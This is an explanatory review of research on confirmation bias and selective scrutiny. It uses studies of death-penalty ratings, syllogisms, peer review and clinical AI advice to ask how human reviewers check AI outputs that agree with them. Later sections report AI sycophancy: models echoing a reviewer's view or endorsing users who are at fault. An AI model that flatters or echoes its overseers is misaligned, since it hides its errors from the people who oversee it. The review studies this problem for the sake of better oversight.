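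One possible reason is that each side knows more facts that support its own view. To limit this, Edwards and Smith ran a second experiment with 85 students at Brown University who held clear views on the death penalty and had scored near the average on a test of the facts about it. Everyone read the same argument for abolition. Those who disagreed with it listed an average of 5.21 thoughts, and those who agreed listed 3.45. Opponents of abolition raised about four objections each, and supporters about one. If people had only reported what they remembered, both groups should have listed about the same number. Edwards and Smith concluded that people deliberately search for material to use against an argument they disagree with, but not against one they agree with.

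Taber and Lodge saw a similar pattern when they asked the students in their second experiment to comment on four arguments each. The students wrote far more comments on arguments that went against their views, nearly all of them hostile. In some of these comments, students gave no reasoning and said only that they disliked the argument or its conclusion.

People who raise more objections have not necessarily found more faults. Edwards and Smith noticed students making the same point twice in different words. One student, objecting to a ban on adoption by gay couples, wrote that gay couples could care for a child as well as heterosexual couples could, and then that they could provide as much supervision and financial support. In the second experiment, people who disagreed with the argument and felt strongly about the issue repeated themselves most. They may have wanted to keep objecting after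 they ran out of new objections.

The task may also have produced some of the objections, since people who must fill a page with thoughts about a conclusion will probably come up with criticisms that did not occur to them while reading. The counts therefore measure how many objections people can raise when asked, and only indirectly how much they question a claim on their own.

### Ratings of the same evidence

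In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the classic study of how beliefs affect people's judgment of evidence. They selected 48 Stanford students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and showed each student two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither result always came from the better-designed study. The students read each study's result, then its method, some criticisms and a reply to them. They rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how well each study was conducted.

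Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table gives the average quality ratings from both experiments.

| Raters | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, 24 supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 1979, 24 opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Replication, 50 supporters | 4.02 | 0.78 |
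| Replication, 68 opponents | −0.56 | 2.25 |

In both experiments, each side rated the study they agreed with as better conducted, by between 1.8 and 3.2 points. The online raters gave higher ratings overall, perhaps partly because they used a slider on a screen, but the bias was about the same size as in the original.

Lord and his colleagues also reported in 1979 that reading the mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart, but this finding has held up less well than the first. They had asked the students how much their own views had changed, and they had no control group. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also observed polarization in people's reports of their own attitude change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarization after mixed evidence is infrequent. Taber and Lodge compared attitudes before and after the task and did find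 polarization, mainly among students who were knowledgeable or felt strongly.

Guess and Coppock added the missing comparison by randomly giving people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. On the whole, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved toward the evidence they saw. Among people whose initial attitudes were not extreme, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about 0.24. People can evidently rate a study lower because they disagree with its conclusion and still be somewhat persuaded by it. A biased quality rating therefore only imperfectly predicts whether a reviewer will accept or reject a claim.

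Taber and Lodge's students also rated arguments on their own side as stronger, although the researchers repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside. The balance of ratings differed by 33–47% of its possible range between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters on an issue. In three of the four tests, the bias was weak or absent among students with little political knowledge, but in the fourth, on gun control, they were as biased as the knowledgeable students. Each of these subgroups had only about 20 people, so these comparisons are shaky.

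*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments with a total of 18,815 participants. It included only experiments in which people judged nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. This ruled out Taber and Lodge's work, because real arguments for and against gun control differ in more than their conclusions.

The average correlation between congeniality and a favourable evaluation was 0.245. In an experiment with two equal groups, this correlation corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. The average person judging the congenial version would then rate it higher than about 69% of those judging the uncongenial one. The result was statistically significant in 39 of the 51 experiments.

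The size of the bias varied widely. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in 95% of such experiments would fall between 0.003 and 0.486, from practically no effect to a strong one. The 1979 death-penalty study had the second-highest correlation in the collection, 0.643, and one of the smallest samples. An experiment about the Zika virus, with 1,391 people, had a correlation of 0.116. The nine unpublished experiments averaged 0.139, compared with 0.266 for the 42 published ones. A standard check for missing small studies showed no sign of publication bias, but the average in the published literature may still be too high.

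Many of the experiments also had little to do with checking. In 35 of them, people judged things like a policy or a politician's behaviour. A Democrat who likes a welfare plan better when Democrats back it may be biased without having overlooked any mistake. The other 16 experiments used scientific information, which is closer to what someone reviewing AI outputs handles. Their average was slightly higher, at 0.268.

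The meta-analysis drew criticism mainly because it found liberals and conservatives about equally biased (0.235 and 0.255). In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) objected that the original researchers had picked their issues and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between left and right. Ditto replied that the experiments covered many of the most disputed topics in American politics, and that nobody could define a representative sample of all political issues. Which side is more biased hardly matters for oversight, but Baron and Jost's other main objection is relevant to it. They argue that it is rational to judge new information in light of what one already believes.

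Ratings have another limit that no meta-analysis can remove. When two groups rate the same study differently, at least one group is wrong, but the ratings don't show which. In 1979, students who opposed the death penalty gave the study they agreed with −0.3 and the other −2.1. They were too easy on their own side if both studies were poor, or unfair to the other side if both were decent. The ratings also don't show whether the students read one study less carefully or read both with equal care and then applied different standards.

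### Finding errors that are really there

Logic puzzles avoid this problem because they have right answers. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. Edwards and Smith mention earlier experiments in which people were more likely to judge an invalid argument of this kind valid when they believed its conclusion. They think the cause differs from the one in their own experiments, because most theories of these puzzles assume that people fall back on a shortcut when the logic gets too hard. The logic may also get too hard for a reviewer checking a long proof or a complicated piece of code.

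*Motivated reasoning and the Wason selection task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) used a puzzle about how people test a rule. The rule might say that everyone with a certain trait dies young. Four cards represent four people, with each person's trait on one side and age at death on the other. The visible sides read "has the trait", "lacks the trait", "died young" and "died old". Testing the rule requires turning over "has the trait" and "died old", since only those two cards could reveal someone with the trait who died old. Most people fail because they tend to choose "died young", which can agree with the rule but can never refute it.

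Dawson and colleagues reasoned that people who want a rule to be false will look for the card that could refute it. In their first experiment, the rule implied that some participants would die early. These participants solved the puzzle much more often than those for whom the rule was harmless or welcome. A second experiment, with rules about stereotypes, had a similar result.

Suspicion alone could not have produced this improvement. The correct answer is exactly two cards, so someone who distrusted the rule and turned over all four would have got the puzzle wrong. People given the unwelcome rule more often chose the right cards, which suggests better sensitivity and not just a lower threshold for rejection. But a rule about your own early death may simply hold your attention better than other rules do. The task also covers only part of a full review, because people choose which evidence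 to look at but don't have to recognise an error when they see one.

*The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* later used a version of this puzzle to test people just before or just after the 2012 American presidential election, with claims including one that the incumbent always wins when unemployment drops. The results were less clear-cut. People did not simply reason worse about every claim that suited them, because how they reasoned depended on a combination of their ideology, which candidate the claim favoured, and whether the election had already happened.

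In a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche, Hugo Mercier and two colleagues, participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then assessed arguments that supposedly came from other people who had answered differently. On one problem, the researchers secretly switched the answers, so that the "other person's" argument was really the participant's own. Many of those who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it was invalid than when it was valid, so they were not simply rejecting any argument they thought was someone else's.

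The wording of the argument was the same both times, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why these participants missed the fault when they first wrote it. The reason they became more critical is less clear, because the switch made the argument seem to come from someone else and also made it contradict the answer they believed they had given. A person reviewing an AI's output did not write it, so only the contradiction carries over directly. If the main cause was that people are lenient toward their own work, the experiment is less relevant to AI outputs that merely agree with the reviewer.

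The experiment that most resembles professional oversight is a trial Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues published in 2010. They sent each reviewer for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented research paper. The versions were almost identical, except that one reported a positive result, that the treatments differed in effect, and the other reported no difference. Both contained the same deliberate errors. Reviewers caught fewer errors in the version with the positive result. They also gave its methods section a higher score, although the wording was the same in both, and were more likely to recommend it for publication.

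The reviewers were experienced and doing their usual job, and the researchers knew exactly which errors there were to find. But Emerson and her colleagues varied whether the paper's finding was positive or null, not whether it fit each reviewer's opinion, so some reviewers may have doubted the positive finding or been glad of the null one. A null result could also make reviewers look for flaws whatever they believed beforehand, because they may wonder whether the study was good enough to detect a difference. Counting the planted errors that reviewers caught doesn't show how often they objected to things that weren't errors, so the reviewers of the null version may have been more perceptive or just more inclined to complain.

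### How well the evidence supports each link

It is fairly well established that people with firm views on a subject spend less time on claims they agree with. Two research teams found this, one of which had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. But the difference is a matter of seconds on short texts and may partly reflect familiarity. It is small or even reversed among people who know or care little about the topic, so a person reviewing AI output who has no opinion on its subject may not show it at all.

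The evidence that people raise fewer objections to agreeable claims is somewhat stronger. The difference was large in Edwards and Smith's second experiment, where both sides knew about the same amount, and Taber and Lodge also found it using different arguments. The main doubt is whether people would raise those objections if they weren't asked to.

The evidence on error-catching is the most relevant but also the most limited. The results of the puzzle experiments and the peer-review trial mostly agree, which is encouraging because the studies are so different. But each study defines an agreeable claim differently, as a conclusion readers believe, a rule they have no reason to fear, an argument of their own, or a positive finding. None of the studies shows that people missed errors because they spent less time looking. To test that, researchers would have to record reviewers' beliefs in advance,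 plant the same errors in texts that support those beliefs and texts that contradict them, and vary the time allowed for reading.

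## When checking agreeable claims less is reasonable, and when it is not

A reviewer with limited time has to choose which outputs to check, and it seems sensible to choose the ones she disagrees with. If she knows her subject, an output that contradicts what she believes is more likely to be wrong than one that matches it. The experiments on selective scrutiny showed that people treat agreeable and disagreeable claims differently, but few showed that people would have made fewer mistakes by treating both alike.

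### Why a surprising claim can lower trust in its source

In 1993, Jonathan Koehler published two studies in which advanced science students and practising scientists judged research reports. Both groups rated a report more highly when its results agreed with their existing beliefs. The difference was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. Koehler argued that judging reports this way might be defensible under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, but he also gave reasons against doing so in science.

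An invented example shows how the defence works. A listener thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. She hears about it from a source she thinks is 50% likely to be reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one affirms or denies the claim at random. She therefore expects a reliable source to affirm the claim with 80% probability and an unreliable one with 50%. If the source affirms it, her estimate of the chance that the source is reliable rises from 50% to 62%, because (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) is about 0.62. If the source denies it, her estimate falls to 29%. Another listener, who thinks the claim is only 20% likely, would reason just as correctly but reach the opposite opinion of the source.

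In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) use this argument against the usual reading of the 1979 death-penalty experiment, in which students on each side rated the study they agreed with as better conducted. The students knew the studies only from reports, so a surprising result gave them some reason to doubt the report.

The argument only partly fits that experiment, because the students also had a description of each study's method and so had less need to guess the study's quality from its result. Koehler's finding that beliefs mattered less for specific judgments suggests that people rely less on their beliefs when they have something definite to assess.

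Hahn and Harris accept that this way of reasoning can sometimes leave a person believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who could correct her. They cite a computer simulation by Erik Olsson, in which agents followed Bayes' rule and judged each other's reliability by what they reported. Some agents got stuck in this way, but most converged on the truth. However, the agents also received information directly from the world, which a reviewer gets only by checking something.

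Hahn and Harris would call a tendency a bias in the sense that matters only if it leads people away from the truth on average, across many kinds of cases, and a workable alternative would do better. For a reviewer, the alternative is to spend the same checking time on different outputs.

### Wishes and prior beliefs

Many of the experiments compared people with different politics. Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already believe, so either difference could explain why they rate the same study differently. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that common experimental designs often cannot show that political motives caused the result. The 51 experiments in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues are more open to this objection than the 1992 saliva test, which compared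 groups with equivalent prior beliefs.

People can also cling to a first impression when they have nothing to gain from it. Hahn and Harris describe experiments from the 1960s in which researchers drew coloured chips from a bag, and participants estimated whether it held 60% red chips and 40% blue ones or the reverse. When later draws should have cancelled out earlier ones, the estimates did not always return to their starting point. When participants had to pay for each draw, they often bought fewer than would have maximised their expected winnings, although some studies found the opposite. Participants had little apparent reason to care which colour was more common, yet psychologists often cite such results as evidence of motivated reasoning.

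The difference between a wish and a belief matters for oversight because the Bayesian defence covers only beliefs. If an experienced engineer has good reasons to think some code is sound, an AI review that agrees with her is more likely to be right. But if she only hopes the code is sound, liking the review gives her no evidence about whether it missed a bug.

### Does belief change the threshold or the ability to spot errors?

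If people reason more carefully about conclusions they doubt, they should be better at telling good arguments from bad ones when the conclusion is unbelievable. Jonathan Evans and two colleagues tested this in 1983 with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The table shows the share of arguments that people rejected in their first experiment, calculated from the results reported in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018).

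| Conclusion | Invalid arguments rejected (catch rate) | Valid arguments rejected (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Believable, e.g. some addictive things are not cigarettes | 8% | 8% |
| Unbelievable, e.g. some cigarettes are not addictive | 92% | 54% |

When people believed the conclusion, they rejected valid and invalid arguments equally often, as if they had not examined the logic. As one explanation, Evans and his colleagues suggested that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason only when a conclusion seems false.

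Later researchers usually measured reasoning by subtracting the percentage of invalid arguments people accepted from the percentage of valid ones. In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this is misleading. Suppose one person accepts 84% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones, while another accepts 31% and 7%. The gaps are 34 and 24 points, but both people distinguish valid from invalid arguments about equally well (a sensitivity, or d′, of about 1) and differ only in how readily they accept an argument. Using confidence ratings, Dube and his colleagues found that acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments fell on roughly the same curve whether the conclusions were believable or unbelievable. People needed more doubt to reject a believable conclusion, but they were no worse at telling whether it followed than they were with an unbelievable one.

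Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that the data could also mean that a believable conclusion makes every argument look stronger, whether valid or not, while the person's standard for rejecting arguments stays the same. In the usual model, shifting the bell curves for valid and invalid arguments together has the same effect as moving the line that represents the person's standard.

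Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to test whether believability changes how strong an argument looks or the standard it must meet to be accepted. They gave one group of 40 students only believable conclusions and another group of 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believability changes how strong arguments look, each group would adjust its standard to the arguments it saw, and both would accept about the same share. The group with believable conclusions accepted more, much as people do when they see both kinds. This favours a change in the standard, although people may bring a fixed standard from everyday life instead of adjusting it to the arguments they see. Under either explanation, people accept more invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable.

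Another concern was that Dube and his colleagues had pooled the answers of people who differed in ability and caution. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allowed for differences between people and between problems. Average sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the evidence for practically no difference was about seven times as strong as the evidence for a difference.

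But the average combines people who differ. In one of the studies, 182 participants also took a three-question test of whether they think past an obvious but wrong answer. Trippas and colleagues found that the 111 who got at least one question right had a sensitivity of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. Among the 71 who got none right, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde also found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, which summarises that work, the effect also depended on high ability and unlimited time. Professional reviewers are more like capable people working on hard problems without a strict time limit than like the average participant, so believing a conclusion may lower their sensitivity as well as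 raise their threshold.

Judgments of news look more like a pure change of threshold. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people rated the accuracy of true news and false news, the latter mostly identified by fact-checkers. Fourteen of the articles compared news that suited participants' politics with news that did not. People told true from false about equally well in both cases (the difference was 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant), but they were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations.

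Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they disagree with, rather than too gullible about news they agree with. They compared how much people doubt true news with how much they believe false news, and for agreeable news the two errors were about equal. This conclusion is less reassuring for oversight. If people tell true from false equally well in both kinds of news but accept agreeable news more readily, they must also accept more false news when it is agreeable.

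Whether people lean toward doubt or belief also depends on which false stories researchers choose. In three of the articles, researchers collected headlines as news outlets published them, rather than taking false ones from fact-checking sites. Pfänder and Altay report that participants in these studies were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and erred toward belief. AI errors may be more like these headlines, since nobody has flagged them as suspicious beforehand. Participants only rated the news, so the results don't show how hard they would have looked for errors if they could have investigated.

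### When a check is worth its cost

Hahn and Harris point out that choosing what information to collect is itself a decision, which a person should base on its expected value. For a reviewer who will accept an output unless she finds a fault, this leads to a simple rule. Let q be the chance that the output is wrong, s the chance that a check finds the fault, L the loss she avoids by finding it, and c the cost of the check. (Here c is a cost, not the measure of threshold that had the same letter earlier.) Without a check, her expected loss is q × L. With a check, she pays c and still suffers the loss if the check misses the fault, so her expected loss is c + q × (1 − s) × L. The check is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

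q × s × L > c

The rule assumes that checks never lead her to reject a correct output. If they sometimes do, she has to subtract the expected loss due to those mistakes from the left-hand side.

Suppose a reviewer answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90% correctly, and that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong. Over 1,000 questions, both are right on 630 and both are wrong on 30, so they agree on 660, and the AI is wrong on 4.5% of those. They disagree on the other 340, and the AI is wrong on 70 of them, or 20.6%.

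Now suppose that a wrong answer takes 100 minutes to repair, and that a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 12.5%. A check saves an average of 3.6 minutes of repairs when the AI agrees with the reviewer and 16.5 minutes when it disagrees, so she should check only the disagreements. This selective scrutiny is the right policy here even though it misses the 30 errors that she and the AI share.

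### When the AI echoes the reviewer

The calculation changes if the AI repeats the reviewer's answer on a random half of the questions. All 500 of those answers agree with hers, and 150 are wrong because hers are. On the other 500 questions, the AI answers independently, as before. It agrees with her on 330, of which it gets 15 wrong, and disagrees on 170, of which it gets 35 wrong.

| AI's answers | Compared with the reviewer's | Number | Wrong | Error rate | Share of all errors |
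|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Agree | 660 | 30 | 4.5% | 30% |
| Independent | Disagree | 340 | 70 | 20.6% | 70% |
| Half echoed | Agree | 830 | 165 | 19.9% | 82.5% |
| Half echoed | Disagree | 170 | 35 | 20.6% | 17.5% |

The error rate among disagreements stays the same because the AI never disagrees when it echoes. But agreements are now wrong almost as often as disagreements, and checking one takes 10 minutes and saves about 16 minutes of repairs on average. If the reviewer still checks only disagreements, she will catch about 28 of the 200 errors, compared with about 56 out of 100 when the AI was independent.

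With these costs, the AI's agreements become worth checking once it echoes her on about 23% of the questions. Above about 53%, the AI's agreements are wrong more often than its disagreements.

Her threshold for rejecting an output should change too. In the bell-curve model, the threshold that minimises her expected loss is:

best threshold = ln[((1 − q) × F) / (q × L)] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm and F is the loss from rejecting a correct output. If both kinds of mistake cause the same loss and d′ is 1, her best threshold with the independent AI is about 3.0 for agreements and 1.35 for disagreements, so she would be right to require much more doubt before rejecting an answer she agrees with. With the echoing AI, the best thresholds are 1.39 and 1.35, so agreement should make almost no difference.

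People may not adjust well when believability is a poor guide. Stephens and colleagues made half of the arguments with believable conclusions valid, and half of those with unbelievable conclusions, so believability was no clue to validity. Participants still relied on it, even though they had been told to judge only the logic. They had presumably learned in everyday life that believable conclusions are usually safe to accept.

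A reviewer could sometimes notice the echoing from how often the AI agrees with her. In the example, she is right on 70% of questions, so an AI can match her correct answers on at most 70%. If it agrees with her on 83%, it must be repeating her mistakes on at least 13%. But she can only work this out if she knows how often she is wrong. If she thought she was right 90% of the time, 83% agreement is what she would expect from an independent AI that was right 91% of the time.

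Errors can also overlap without any echoing, for instance because the reviewer and the AI learned the same popular myth. Suppose the AI is still right 90% of the time and the reviewer 70%. If their errors are independent, she is also wrong on 30% of the questions the AI gets wrong. If that share rises to 75%, the AI is wrong 10% of the time whether or not she agrees with it, so disagreement no longer helps her decide what to check.

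The AI's and clinicians' errors overlapped less in the skin-cancer cases that Wies and colleagues sorted. The AI was wrong in 15% of the cases where it agreed with the clinician's first diagnosis and 29% of the cases where it disagreed. If their errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 11% and 32%. Disagreement was still a useful warning, but half of the AI's errors were in cases where it agreed with the clinician.

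Checking agreeable outputs less is therefore reasonable only while the AI's errors are largely independent of the reviewer's. Sycophancy makes them dependent when the AI can infer the reviewer's view from the prompt. Even when the prompt doesn't reveal that view, training on human approval can lead the AI to make the same mistake as the reviewer, if the people who rated its outputs shared the reviewer's false belief.

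When the reviewer and the AI share errors, the kind of check also matters. If the reviewer still holds the same mistaken beliefs when she rereads, and so finds only 20% of the errors among the echoing AI's agreements, she spends 10 minutes to save about 4 minutes of repairs on average. She would do better to consult a source that does not depend on her beliefs or the AI's, such as a legal database.

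## How people review AI advice that matches their own view

Checking mainly the answers you disagree with works well when an AI's errors are mostly unrelated to yours, but badly when they overlap. To study how people treat advice that matches or contradicts their own view, researchers usually ask each person for a judgment, show them an AI's advice, and ask again. Most of these studies come from medicine. They mainly record whether people changed their minds, which doesn't show how carefully they checked the advice.

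### Advice that confirms or contradicts a first answer

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, pick one of three diagnoses, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. A computer voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a reason, and participants picked again. The researchers had written the AI's recommendations beforehand and randomly selected which four of the eight would match the participant's first choice.

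Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Not counting the time spent listening, they took an average of 6.0 seconds to choose after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after agreement. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

In the eye-tracking study of dermatologists, harder images may have caused both longer looking and more disagreement. The random draw in this experiment removes that problem, so the contradiction itself must have caused the delay. But participants may not have spent the extra three seconds looking for faults. Those who heard a different diagnosis had to choose between two instead of selecting their own again. The researchers, who are not doctors, also did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment cannot show whether quick agreement let errors through.

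Confidence also shifted unevenly, rising by 0.96 points when the AI agreed with participants but falling by only 0.09 when it contradicted them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that people who simply deferred to the AI would have adjusted about equally in both directions, and conclude that participants gave extra weight to advice that suited them.

The small average drop combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction became 0.36 points less confident in it, while people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the AI's diagnosis than they had been in their own. The switchers had presumably lost most of their confidence in their original diagnosis, but nobody asked them to rate it again. The AI had failed to persuade those who kept theirs, so their confidence would tend to fall less. The ratings therefore understate how much contradiction changed people's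 views, and simple deference remains a possible explanation.

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the right answers were known. The researchers selected cases where a pathologist's estimate of the share of tumour cells was off by more than five percentage points both before and after seeing the AI's number. In 78 of these cases, the AI's number was within 15 points of the pathologist's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, it was further away. The AI's number had more weight in the final estimate when it was close (0.60, compared with 0.25 for the pathologist's own first estimate) than when it was further away (0.43, compared with 0.47). The pathologists were also more confident when the numbers were close (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24).

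However, the selection of cases probably exaggerates the difference. The AI's number was always wrong in the close group, but could be right in the other. When a pathologist adopted a correct number, the final estimate was correct and the case dropped out of the analysis. This removed some cases in which pathologists had accepted advice that contradicted them. A simpler measure, the share of the distance that pathologists moved toward the AI's number, differed much less between the groups (0.55 and 0.49). The experts clearly accepted numbers that repeated their own mistakes, but it is less clear that they were more lenient toward those numbers than toward others.

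In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental-health professionals and psychology students assessed written cases and received recommendations from a mock AI. They trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgment.

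An expert may be right to give her own judgment more weight, but her scepticism can also lead her to reject AI advice without checking it. In its guidance, Health Education England warns clinicians against accepting AI information uncritically when it fits their intuition, and against "rejection bias", which means dismissing it without due consideration when it doesn't.

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) asked eleven physicians to reason aloud as they diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children. They made 330 diagnoses in all, working first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation as well. When the AI repeated a physician's mistake, the physician seemed to trust it blindly and did not look for more information. The sample is very small, but this is unusually direct evidence that people stop checking when an AI agrees with them.

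These cases of false confirmation made up over two-thirds of all the errors. Rosenbacke uses this figure to argue against a proposal to treat AI as a second medical opinion that requires no further action when it agrees with the physician. The physicians had already made these errors, so the AI didn't cause them, but it failed to expose them. The proportion varies with how often the physician and the AI are wrong together. In the skin-cancer cases that Wies and colleagues sorted, false confirmation accounted for 131 of the 413 errors that remained after the AI's advice, or just under a third.

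### When an AI argues for the wrong answer

People have more chance to find faults when they can question the AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) mainly studied debates between two AIs but also ran 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. The 68 judges were members of the public, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones.

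Each judge first decided whether a claim about COVID-19 was true or false. The adviser, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-4o, then argued for one of the two answers, with citations. The researchers assigned its position at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The judge could question the adviser before giving a final answer. In the table, the adviser's position counts as rejected if the judge's final answer was the opposite one. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are calculated with the earlier formulas.

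| Adviser's position | Wrong positions rejected | Correct positions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the judge's first answer | 18.9% (17 of 90) | 10.4% (14 of 135) | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Contradicts the judge's first answer | 49.3% (69 of 140) | 25.3% (21 of 83) | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Judges seem to have been worse at telling right from wrong when the adviser agreed with them, but the gap in sensitivity was 0.27 with a standard error of about 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same judges took part in many sessions. The gap in threshold is about five times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. The skin-cancer cases had a similar pattern, with little difference in sensitivity and a large one in threshold.

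Judges whose first answer matched a wrong position had to change their minds to reject it, while judges who started with the right answer only had to keep that answer.

Judges with mainstream views were especially bad at telling the adviser's wrong positions from its correct ones when it agreed with them. They rejected 4 of its 43 wrong positions and 6 of its 68 correct ones, which is almost the same rate. Sceptical judges rejected 13 of 47 wrong positions and 8 of 67 correct ones. These numbers are small, and the sceptics also rejected more of the adviser's positions when it contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong, so they may just have trusted it less.

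### Deferring to machines in general

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they may follow a wrong recommendation. Following a wrong recommendation is a failure of scrutiny if they never looked at the evidence against it, but not if they saw that evidence and decided that the machine must know better.

Deference can also make it seem that people check agreeable advice less. Suppose half of a group always adopt the AI's answer, the other half always keep their own, and nobody checks anything. Nobody will reject advice that matches their first answer. When the advice contradicts it, half will reject the advice and half will change their answer. In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people changed their diagnosis 1.2% of the time when the advice matched it and 45.7% of the time when the advice contradicted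 it, which is close to what such a group would produce.

People also tend to check human advice less when it matches their own view. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from humans. On three tasks, such as identifying the city in a photograph, people acted on the advice more often when they thought it came from an AI. On the fourth, spotting sarcasm, they acted on it more often when they thought it came from humans. These preferences matched their beliefs about whether people or AI were better at each task. Whether the advice agreed with a person's first answer separately affected how they used it.

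A person who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised experiment in which an AI generated diagnoses for two groups of physicians, but only one group saw them. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for those who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the figures imply that about seven in ten of the matching errors would have occurred even if the physicians had not seen the suggestion.

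Primary care offers many possible diagnoses, so unrelated errors would seldom coincide. The physicians and the AI presumably found the same cases misleading.

Advice that contradicts people can also do harm. In the sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, judges changed 71 of their 140 initially correct answers to wrong ones after the adviser argued against them. Across all the answers the adviser contradicted, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. When the adviser agreed, accuracy barely changed (60.0% to 61.3%), and judges mostly kept the errors they had already made.

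Clinicians are vulnerable to this too. In the data from Wies and colleagues, the 15 best clinicians made 26 errors in 205 cases without AI help and 38 with it. In 12 of those 38, they had given up a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Some of the overall decline may be unrelated to the AI, because people selected for a high score in one round tend to score lower in the next.

In an older pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, the share of general practitioners' diagnoses that were correct fell by 24 percentage points after they saw wrong advice from a fictitious AI, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes work by Dratsch and others in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience perform worse.

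Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less of it among people at the United States Military Academy than among the general public. The paper also concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Similarly, training that makes reviewers less deferential might not make them stricter with outputs they agree with.

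### Whether people notice that an AI is flattering them

An AI that can tell what its user thinks may agree for that reason alone. A user who recognised this could discount the agreement, but the evidence suggests that people often don't.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports how often 11 language models endorsed what their users had done. The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. On posts where the community had judged the writer to be at fault, the models disagreed with that verdict in 51% of cases on average. Newer models may behave differently, but the researchers also tested how people respond to flattery, and those findings should stay relevant for longer.

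In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and an AI's response to it, and answered as if they were the person asking. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. In both experiments, the AI endorsed the user's actions for some participants but not for others. Those who received the endorsement were more convinced that they were in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

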